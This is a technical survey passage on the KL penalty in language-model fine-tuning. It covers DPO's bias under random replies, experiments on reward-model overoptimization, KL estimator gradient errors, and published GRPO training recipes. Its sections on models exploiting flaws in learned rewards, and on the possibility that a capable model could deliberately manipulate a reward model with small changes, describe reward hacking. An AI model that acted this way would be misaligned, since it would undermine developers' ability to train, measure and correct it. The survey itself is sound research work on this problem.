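$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V(h_0) - \sum_t\left(V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(h_{t+1})\right]\right),$$

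where the expectation is over the possible replies. The last sum is luck: how much better each reply turned out than the average. With deterministic transitions it is zero, and DPO's derivation goes through. With random replies it differs between two transcripts, so it does not cancel when people compare them, and DPO treats good luck as good judgment.

For example, suppose an agent can tidy a user's files by hand, for a sure reward of 1, or run a script. The script earns 2 in 80 percent of cases, but in the other 20 percent it deletes something important and earns −4. Its average reward is 0.8, so tidying by hand is better. Let β = 1 and let the reference model choose each option half the time.

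| Training method | Probability of running the script |
|---|---|
| Exact KL-regularized optimum | 0.45 |
| DPO on the model's own tokens | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning with exponential weights on the model's own tokens | 0.69 |
| DPO on the whole transcript, including the script's output | 0.69 |

The DPO-trained model overuses the script because a comparison records which transcript lost but not how badly. People prefer a successful run to the manual job 73 percent of the time and a disastrous one less than 1 percent of the time, so the script wins 59 percent of comparisons overall. Exponential weights make the opposite mistake about size by exaggerating the gains and nearly ignoring the disaster. The last row assumes the reference model predicts the script's output accurately. DPO then trains the model to assign success a probability of 99.9 percent, although the script succeeds no more often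 than before.

RLHF with PPO targets the exact optimum here, as it does for the gamble. Random replies therefore cause more problems for the shortcuts derived from the tilted distribution than for the original objective.

Developers of agents have adopted partial remedies. Search-R1, a 2025 method for training models to use a search engine, leaves the retrieved text out of the training loss, so the model does not learn to produce replies it cannot control. In the script example, this removes the false expectation of success, but DPO would still choose the script too often. Agent Q, a 2024 web-agent method, compares individual actions using values averaged over several explored continuations. This addresses the problem directly, because a lucky run counts as only one outcome among several. It requires an environment that can be reset and retried, which is easier with a website than with a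 person.

Another proposal is to penalize changes in how often the agent reaches each state. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to 2024 work by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-workers, who found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective. A small change in an agent's words can lead to a very different conversation, as it did with the silent teacher. But Kwa and colleagues warn that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL penalties on states.

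Much recent theory still assumes that the model controls the next state. Kwa and colleagues make this assumption explicitly when they extend their theorem from rewards to language models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents tool use as finding a path through a fixed graph of calls, in which each choice leads to one known node. Tan and Hong use the trained model's own output probabilities as the transition probabilities between states. These are reasonable models of a block-stacking puzzle or of a system revising its own answer. But modeling a search engine whose results change, or a user who may misunderstand a question, requires averaging over possible replies, as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning already did in 2010.

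## Controlled experiments on the KL penalty and the reference model

Theorems about the KL penalty mostly describe worst cases, such as rewards with heavy-tailed errors. To learn what the penalty does in ordinary training, researchers vary the penalty or the reference model and hold everything else fixed. In an influential 2022 experiment of this kind, the penalty achieved little that stopping training early would not have.

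### Overoptimization against a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize a language model against a learned reward before quality falls. Human judgments of so many policies would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

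The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the initial model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the curves by trial rather than by derivation, but the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The KL of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the prediction extended from about 6 nats to about 10.

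The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, which makes the peak very sensitive to b. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4, and lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20. In the fitted curves, a was about the same for every proxy, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A six-billion-parameter language model gained less from the training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

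Independent, light-tailed noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the noise and the gold score were both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the expected gold score by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

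None of these reinforcement-learning runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward. This is expected in theory, because the tilted distribution has the highest learned reward of any policy at the same KL. The gold score at a given KL did not measurably change. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping an unpenalized run early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

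A KL budget that works for one method may also be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, though its best gold score was higher. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting any reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

The fitted curve also suggests a benefit from collecting new labels during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

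$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### How much KL the data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the best KL depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Their derivation uses the Gibbs variational principle, which also gives the tilted optimum. For a policy with a KL of K from the reference and any positive number t, it implies

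$$t \times \text{gain} \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by t and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, the two limits together are

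$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 nats of additional KL. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 12 percent.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. The good fit is a little surprising, because the theoretical model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models generalize. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct tilting of the reference distribution, so they confirm how much can be gained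 at a given KL but do not test a penalty during reinforcement learning.

### Direct methods overoptimize too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge-loss method), each at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

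For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL from the reference model increased. With a small β, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, as its designers intended, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no overoptimization.

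Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about as well as their curve, and this is the form they use for best-of-n. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL grows, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

Developers would have trouble noticing the decline from their training statistics. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the log-ratios' accuracy in ranking the preference pairs had a clear relation to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply exploiting length. Weaker models did rely more on length, but correcting for it in the loss did not remove the hump. These results would be consistent with DPO's coverage problem, its lack of control over responses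 missing from the data.

### An entropy bonus in place of the reference

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, one of the ancestors of RLHF, needs no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether its entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They started from SimPO's loss, which also has no reference model. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so DPO's derivation carries over. With α as the weight on the entropy, the reference terms cancel, which leaves

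$$p(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(\alpha\log\pi^*(y_w) - \alpha\log\pi^*(y_l)\right),$$

where σ is now the logistic function. This is SimPO without its division by length and its margin. Çağatan and Akgün describe those two parts as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Dividing by length in fact breaks a step of it, since the log Z terms cancel only if both responses have the same temperature.

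If SimPO solves a maximum-entropy problem on recorded data, the same objective might also work on fresh samples. Çağatan and Akgün tried this with the same three sizes of Pythia model and the same summarization task, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They subtracted one of two terms from the learned reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y).$$

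The KL penalty, with β = 0.05, gave stable training for all three models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The entropy bonus led to rapid overoptimization in every model tested at that rate. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, all six entropy coefficients produced models no better than the starting point, even when the rate was lowered to 10⁻⁷ and then to 5 × 10⁻⁸. The other two models trained stably with the entropy bonus at 10⁻⁷. For the smallest, a coefficient of zero worked about as well, so its stability came from the low learning rate rather than the entropy bonus.

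Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term acts once a model starts to drift. The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference and pulls it back. An entropy bonus gives more reward as the model's responses become less probable, as they also do when text degenerates. In the entropy runs, each update tended to move the policy further than the one before. Tightening PPO's limit on updates from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

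They then reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalized entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate and gave win rates close to those with the KL penalty. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient worked with either sign.

The comparison between the entropy bonus and the KL penalty does not isolate the effect of the reference model, because the two terms also differ in strength. The entropy term was divided by summary length and the KL term was not. For a summary of the maximum length, 53 tokens, even the largest entropy coefficient of 0.5 gives each token's log-probability a weight of only 0.009, compared with 0.05 in the KL runs. A stronger entropy bonus probably would not have helped, though, since the smallest model did better with the sign reversed.

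SimPO can work on recorded data without a reference model, partly because its fixed margin can roughly imitate the reference model's contribution to each comparison, which stayed within a narrow range during DPO training of the smallest model. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every margin tested, and it did well only at a lower rate. Çağatan and Akgün also report that they could not reproduce the published results for χPO's chi-squared penalty, which weakens the evidence for that alternative to KL.

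### An unbiased estimate with the wrong gradient

All of these experiments rely on the training code reducing the intended divergence. Often it does not, because programs estimate the KL from samples, and a good estimate can have the wrong gradient.

Let $\rho(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ again be the log-ratio of a response sampled from the trained model. The two most common estimators, which practitioners call K1 and K3, are

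$$\text{K1} = \rho(y), \qquad \text{K3} = e^{-\rho(y)} - 1 + \rho(y).$$

K1 averages to the reverse KL by definition. K3 does too, because $e^{-\rho}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which averages to one over samples from π. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than K1. The values for the tilted distribution of the three-response example at β = 1 are as follows.

| Response | Probability | K1 | K3 |
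|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.294 | −0.869 | 0.515 |
| B | 0.285 | 0.131 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.421 | 2.131 | 1.250 |
| Average | | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Changing the model's parameters changes the KL in two ways. It changes how often each response occurs, and it changes the log-ratio of each response:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \rho(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\rho(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho\,\nabla\log\pi\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

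The last term is always zero, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. The whole gradient therefore comes from changes in how often each response is sampled.

If a developer adds K1 to the loss, the program differentiates the log-ratios of the sampled responses but treats the sampling as fixed. It therefore computes only the last term of the gradient, which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. If the developer instead subtracts K1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, the policy-gradient update multiplies K1 by ∇log π, which gives the correct term.

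With K3 in the loss, the extra part of the estimator supplies a gradient of its own:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\text{K3}\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the effect incidental. Multiplying $e^{-\rho}-1$ by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the penalty's strength by the same constant. They also point out the opposite case, the estimator ρ²/2. It is biased, averaging 1.07 instead of 0.68 in the example, but its gradient, ρ∇log π, is correct on average.

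The error changes the optimal policy. With K3 in the loss and β = 1, the optimum for the three-response example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.228, 0.120 and 0.652, while the intended optimum gives C only 0.421. Tang and Munos confirmed in small, exactly solvable problems that training with K3 in the loss converged to this unintended kind of optimum, and that drawing more samples did not correct it. When they tried to reduce the KL with K1 in the loss, the KL drifted upwards.

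Text adds another difficulty because each token affects the KL of the tokens after it. Many programs ignore this effect by computing a KL gradient for each token and adding these up. Tang and Munos show that this gives only part of the gradient, even when each token's own gradient is correct. The missing part is the lookahead that the soft Bellman equations provide.

### Four ways to add the penalty

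*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares K1 and K3 in each position while training language models. It also traces the penalty to Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and Rawlik, by way of Jaques, so at least some recent work on language models cites the control literature directly.

K3 in the reward is the placement with the strangest effect. For a response treated as a single action, its expected gradient is

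$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{K3}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Subtracting K3 from the reward thus penalizes the reverse KL but rewards a larger forward KL. Close to the reference, the two are nearly equal, so their effects almost cancel. Further away, the forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability of giving a response that the reference often produces falls toward zero. The intended penalty then rewards the model for making that response even less likely.

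The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was on-policy, meaning every update used fresh samples from the current model.

| Placement | What the term reduces on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable in several runs, including three of Llama's four |
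| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL of each token | Stable |

Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6 percent on two mathematics tests and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology, compared with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the advantage was 16 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in science. These are relative differences, not percentage points. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and in a further test with Qwen, both versions outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

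Shah and colleagues conclude that the unbiased gradient should be the default. The evidence supports this, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally in both positions, as the different optima in the three-response example show. Comparing the methods at equal KL would therefore be fairer. They measured forward KL and entropy, but these measurements did not explain the gap.

The broader results are less favourable to the penalty itself. Increasing β lowered scores in both subjects, and training Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs worked best without a KL term. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from outdated copies of the model. There, runs without a KL term became unstable on a number puzzle and on mathematics, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable. None of the four placements has an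 unbiased gradient in that setting, so the stability cannot come from following the intended objective exactly.

### Drift and forgetting

On-policy training does not by itself keep a model near its reference. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's limit on each update slowed this growth. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons Gao and colleagues could not explain. Çağatan and Akgün's smallest model trained well at a low learning rate with neither a reference nor an entropy bonus, which shows that small steps can keep a model close enough for one run.

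Training with verifiable rewards removes the most obvious reason for staying close to the reference model, since a program that checks answers has no learned errors to exploit. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, still found a form of overoptimization when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The share of correct answers in training kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, peaked after about 140 steps and then fell.

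The team returned to the best checkpoint, made it the new reference model, and continued training with different values of the KL penalty coefficient β. Values from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly, which suggests that an old reference can be worse than none once the model has learned something useful.

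Huang and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL does not heavily penalize a model for dropping some of the reference's solutions, and in their runs a larger β greatly reduced the reverse KL but left the forward KL high. But their main runs used K3 in the loss, whose gradient, by Tang and Munos's analysis, already follows a forward KL at each token. They saw the same pattern with ρ²/2, whose gradient follows the reverse KL. Since both kinds of penalty failed in the same way, the direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

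Their remedy adds one correct response from the reference model to every group of training samples and optimizes a mixture of the trained model and the reference. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 45.8 percent after 200 more steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6 to 54.3 percent after 220 more steps. Periodically replacing the reference with the current model worked better than keeping it fixed. In this experiment, the reference was most useful as a regularly updated source of good examples, a role closer to filtered fine-tuning than to passive dynamics.

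Results from the same models give some evidence about forgetting. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the first model improved from 38.3 to 42.5 percent and Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 56.3 percent. Both also improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. When the team combined the remedy with a different training algorithm, the mathematics score rose by 1.7 points, but GPQA fell by 1.8 and MMLU-Pro by 1.2. The team attributes these losses partly to longer training and partly to that algorithm ignoring many of the added examples. Mathematics could therefore improve without a loss of other knowledge, but these two tests cover only a small part of what a model might forget.

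In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a larger β also lowered scores on science, which was outside the training data. If the KL penalty mainly protected earlier knowledge, a larger β should have helped there. InstructGPT similarly did worse on standard language tests despite its KL penalty.

A KL penalty can still preserve variety. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL term, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it answered every training question correctly. This later loss was drift, since the model had nothing left to learn on those questions. Adding the term preserved more of the variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

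### Small models and artificial judges

None of these experiments trained a language model with more than about eight billion parameters, and their results vary too irregularly with size to extrapolate to larger models. Çağatan and Akgün's middle-sized model was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one. They ran each setting only once, so they could not tell whether this was due to size or chance.

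The experiments on preferences also used other models as judges. Researchers can use a gold reward model to measure errors in the proxy, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, since both are language models with similar training, and a policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to improve. Both Pythia studies used a GPT-4-class judge and tested only one task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts, which gives a model fewer ways to go wrong than a long conversation would.

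Checkable answers avoid the problem of the judge, but the choice of test still matters. Huang and colleagues selected their checkpoints using AIME 2024 and also reported their scores on it, which favours the selected models on that exam. Their gains on AIME 2025 and a third competition are better evidence.

Gao and colleagues also doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought their curves might not hold for models that could. A deliberate strategy might need only a small change in the policy, and a limit on KL would then give little warning.

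## Published training recipes and what they do with the KL term

Developers have trained far larger models than those in the controlled experiments, and their technical reports record whether they kept the KL penalty, how heavily they weighted it and which reference model they used. Between 2022 and 2026, many of them weakened or dropped the penalty, usually after switching from learned rewards to rewards based on answers that a program can check.

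### GRPO and the limit on each update

Most of the recent recipes use GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the reward still to come from a partial response. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. It samples G responses to a prompt and gives each one the advantage

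$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Let $u_i$ be the probability of response i under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that sampled the batch. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints, GRPO maximizes the average of

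$$\min\left(u_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{K3}(y_i),$$

where K3 is the usual estimate of the KL from the reference model.

The clip comes from PPO and compares the current model with the recent version that generated the samples. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled. If the token's advantage is positive, the incentive to raise its probability disappears at 0.12, and if the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears at 0.08. Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the formula but leaves the clip in place.

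Clipping is a trust region that limits how far the model moves on each batch. It cannot keep the model close to its starting point, because the updated model produces the next samples and the limit is then measured from that model. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, lets a token's probability rise by up to 28 percent per batch. At that rate, a token with a probability of one in a thousand could become almost certain in 28 batches.

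Some recipes hardly have even this limit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) takes one gradient step per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and the clip never acts. It also uses no KL penalty. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts. The lower limit becomes −9, which has no effect because a ratio cannot be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a lower ε cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

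### The recipes from 2022 to 2026

Llama 3 is Meta's family of open models, and Tülu 3 is a fully published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Dr. GRPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO without the KL penalty. ProRL is NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, and Kimi K2 comes from Moonshot AI. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe large open models. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a much smaller project on reviewing scientific papers.

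| Recipe | Algorithm | Reference model | β | Where the KL enters | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO | Supervised model, fixed | 0.02 | Reward | Reduce overoptimization |
| DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | GRPO | Instruction-tuned model; refreshed in an iterative version | 0.04 | Loss | Keep the advantage simple to compute |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | DPO | Fine-tuned model, new in each round | 0.1 | Inside the DPO loss | DPO was cheaper than PPO and worked better |
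| Tülu 3, November 2024 | DPO, then PPO | Model entering each stage | 5 for DPO; 0.01 to 0.1 tried for PPO | DPO loss, then reward | Limit overoptimization |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | GRPO | Replaced every 400 steps | 0.001 | Loss | Balance exploration and stability |
| DAPO, March 2025 | GRPO variant | None | 0 | Nowhere | Long reasoning has to diverge |
| Dr. GRPO, March 2025 | GRPO variant | None | 0 | Nowhere | Checkable rewards; memory |
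| ProRL, May 2025 | GRPO with some of DAPO's changes | Replaced when progress stalls | Above 0 | Loss | Stability and variety |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Squared loss on log-ratios | The model that sampled the batch | Above 0 | Inside the squared loss | Stable learning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | GRPO | Refresh schedule not specified | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 | Loss, with a corrected estimator | Domains need different strengths |
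| GLM-5, February 2026 | GRPO variant | None until a final distillation stage | 0 | Nowhere until that stage | Faster improvement |
| ReviewGuard, June 2026 | GRPO | Fine-tuned model, frozen | 0.1 | Loss | Preserve abilities, prevent overoptimization |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation | More than ten specialists, in distillation | Close to earlier DeepSeek settings | Distillation loss | Merge skills without losing them |

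The β values in these recipes can't be compared directly. Tülu 3's version of DPO divides log-probabilities by response length, so for a 500-token response its β of 5 acts like an ordinary β of 0.01. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the strength of a given β relative to the original reward varies from prompt to prompt. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also averages the KL over tokens, so a long response gets no larger a penalty than a short one with the same average KL per token.

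### What a recipe is evidence of

A KL term in a published loss may not have been used in training. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to reason with tools, prints a GRPO loss with a KL penalty but lists the penalty's coefficient, β, as 0.0 in its settings. GLM-5's loss also contains a β, set to 2, but this one is a cutoff for discarding tokens whose probabilities in the training software and the sampling software differ by more than a factor of two, and it does not involve a reference model.

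Secondary accounts of the Kimi recipes also differ. Lambert describes the recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the K1.5 and K2 methods as KL regularization with a moving reference. Both descriptions are defensible for K2, because its loss has no separate reference model but does contain a log-ratio to the model that sampled the batch.

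Developers may also adopt a setting without testing it separately. They change a large model's data, reward and software at the same time, and their reports rarely include failed runs. *GLM-5* states that its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement", but its description of the algorithm reports no comparison with training that kept the term. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps GRPO settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, so its recipe is not independent evidence for them. Closed laboratories publish few such details about their current models, so the table leans towards Chinese companies and open research projects, which copy one another's methods.

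Lambert reports that TMax's developers tested a small KL penalty in their 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose a β of zero.

### A weak anchor that moves

DeepSeek-R1 formally keeps the KL-regularized objective, but its β is so small that the optimum hardly depends on the reference model's success rate. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the tilted distribution raises the log-odds of success by exactly 1/β, a known result that *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies to image generators. At β = 0.1, the increase is 10, which would turn a success rate of 1 percent into 99.5 percent. At β = 0.001, the increase is 1,000, which multiplies the odds by about 10^434. GRPO's reward scaling and K3's biased gradient change the exact figures, but they do not make the KL penalty a tight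 constraint. Within any 400 steps, the size and number of the updates probably restrained the model more than the penalty did.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without prior fine-tuning on examples, for 10,400 steps, divided into 26 periods, each with its own reference model. If training had solved each period exactly, the moving-reference calculation would put the final temperature at β/26, or about 0.00004. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies replacing the reference on the grounds that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

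The KL penalty did not keep R1-Zero's text readable, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though it slightly lowered performance. Ziegler and colleagues had relied on the KL penalty to keep text coherent, whereas DeepSeek partly used a separate reward for this.

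ProRL refreshed the reference for another reason. As its 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted, the KL term came to dominate the loss and progress slowed, so ProRL replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. ProRL argues that studies recommending no penalty usually start from raw pretrained models, whereas its own starting model could already write coherent reasoning, an ability that drift could damage.

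Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such resets. They construct a problem in which the base model produces the best response at least one time in six, and train the model on it with exact gradients. Average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value and takes exponentially many steps to recover. No fixed KL penalty can prevent this and still let the policy end up nearly optimal.

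The gradient step changes a response's logit in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1 and current probabilities of 0.14, 0.80 and 0.06. The average reward is 0.866, so the step raises the logits of B and C by 0.107 and 0.014 times the learning rate, respectively. Although C has the highest reward, it becomes less likely after normalization because B also has an above-average reward and is much more probable.

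A fixed penalty has to be weak for the final policy to earn nearly the maximum reward, and a weak penalty permits this detour. With resets, the penalty can be strong enough in each round to keep the model from losing C. Many small rounds can still reach the optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the problem when the model trains only a final layer on fixed features. Their result supports DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's schedules in principle, but it gives less support to a β of 0.001, since the benefit comes from strong regularization between resets.

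The Kimi method in the same analysis uses the inherited formula more directly. As in DPO, β times a log-ratio stands for the reward minus β log Z, but here the ratio is to $\pi_k$, the model that sampled the batch. The method fits this quantity to the observed rewards by least squares. With no second response to cancel β log Z, it can use the average reward of the sampled responses, $\bar r$, in its place:

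$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\left(r(y) - \bar r - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

The average reward is an accurate replacement for β log Z when β is large. In the original three-response example, the average reward is 0.40, while β log Z is 0.87 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 10. A recipe without a separate reference model can thus still use the optimum from policy search by taking the previous policy as the reference, as AWR did for robots.

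### Three reasons for removing the penalty

The most direct argument for dropping the KL term is that some rewards can be checked. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that a learned reward is reliable only near the text on which people judged it, whereas a program that compares a final answer with the correct one is equally reliable on any text. DeepSeek likewise avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, because models exploited their flaws during long training. It did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward. With so small a β, DeepSeek was in effect relying on early stopping, which had worked about as well as a penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

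DAPO's developers saw no use in a KL penalty for long reasoning, because a model that learns to write thousands of tokens of working, check itself and start again has to move away from the distribution of a model that answered briefly. The KL also accumulates with length. If each token adds 0.01 nats, a response of 10,000 tokens has a KL of 100. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and the penalty in the reward, that response would lose 2 points, while a correct answer earns only 1. At β = 0.001 it would lose 0.1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this implicit penalty on length as a drawback of putting the KL in the reward, as PPO does. The argument supports a smaller β, a per-token average or a refreshed reference at least as well as it supports removing the penalty.

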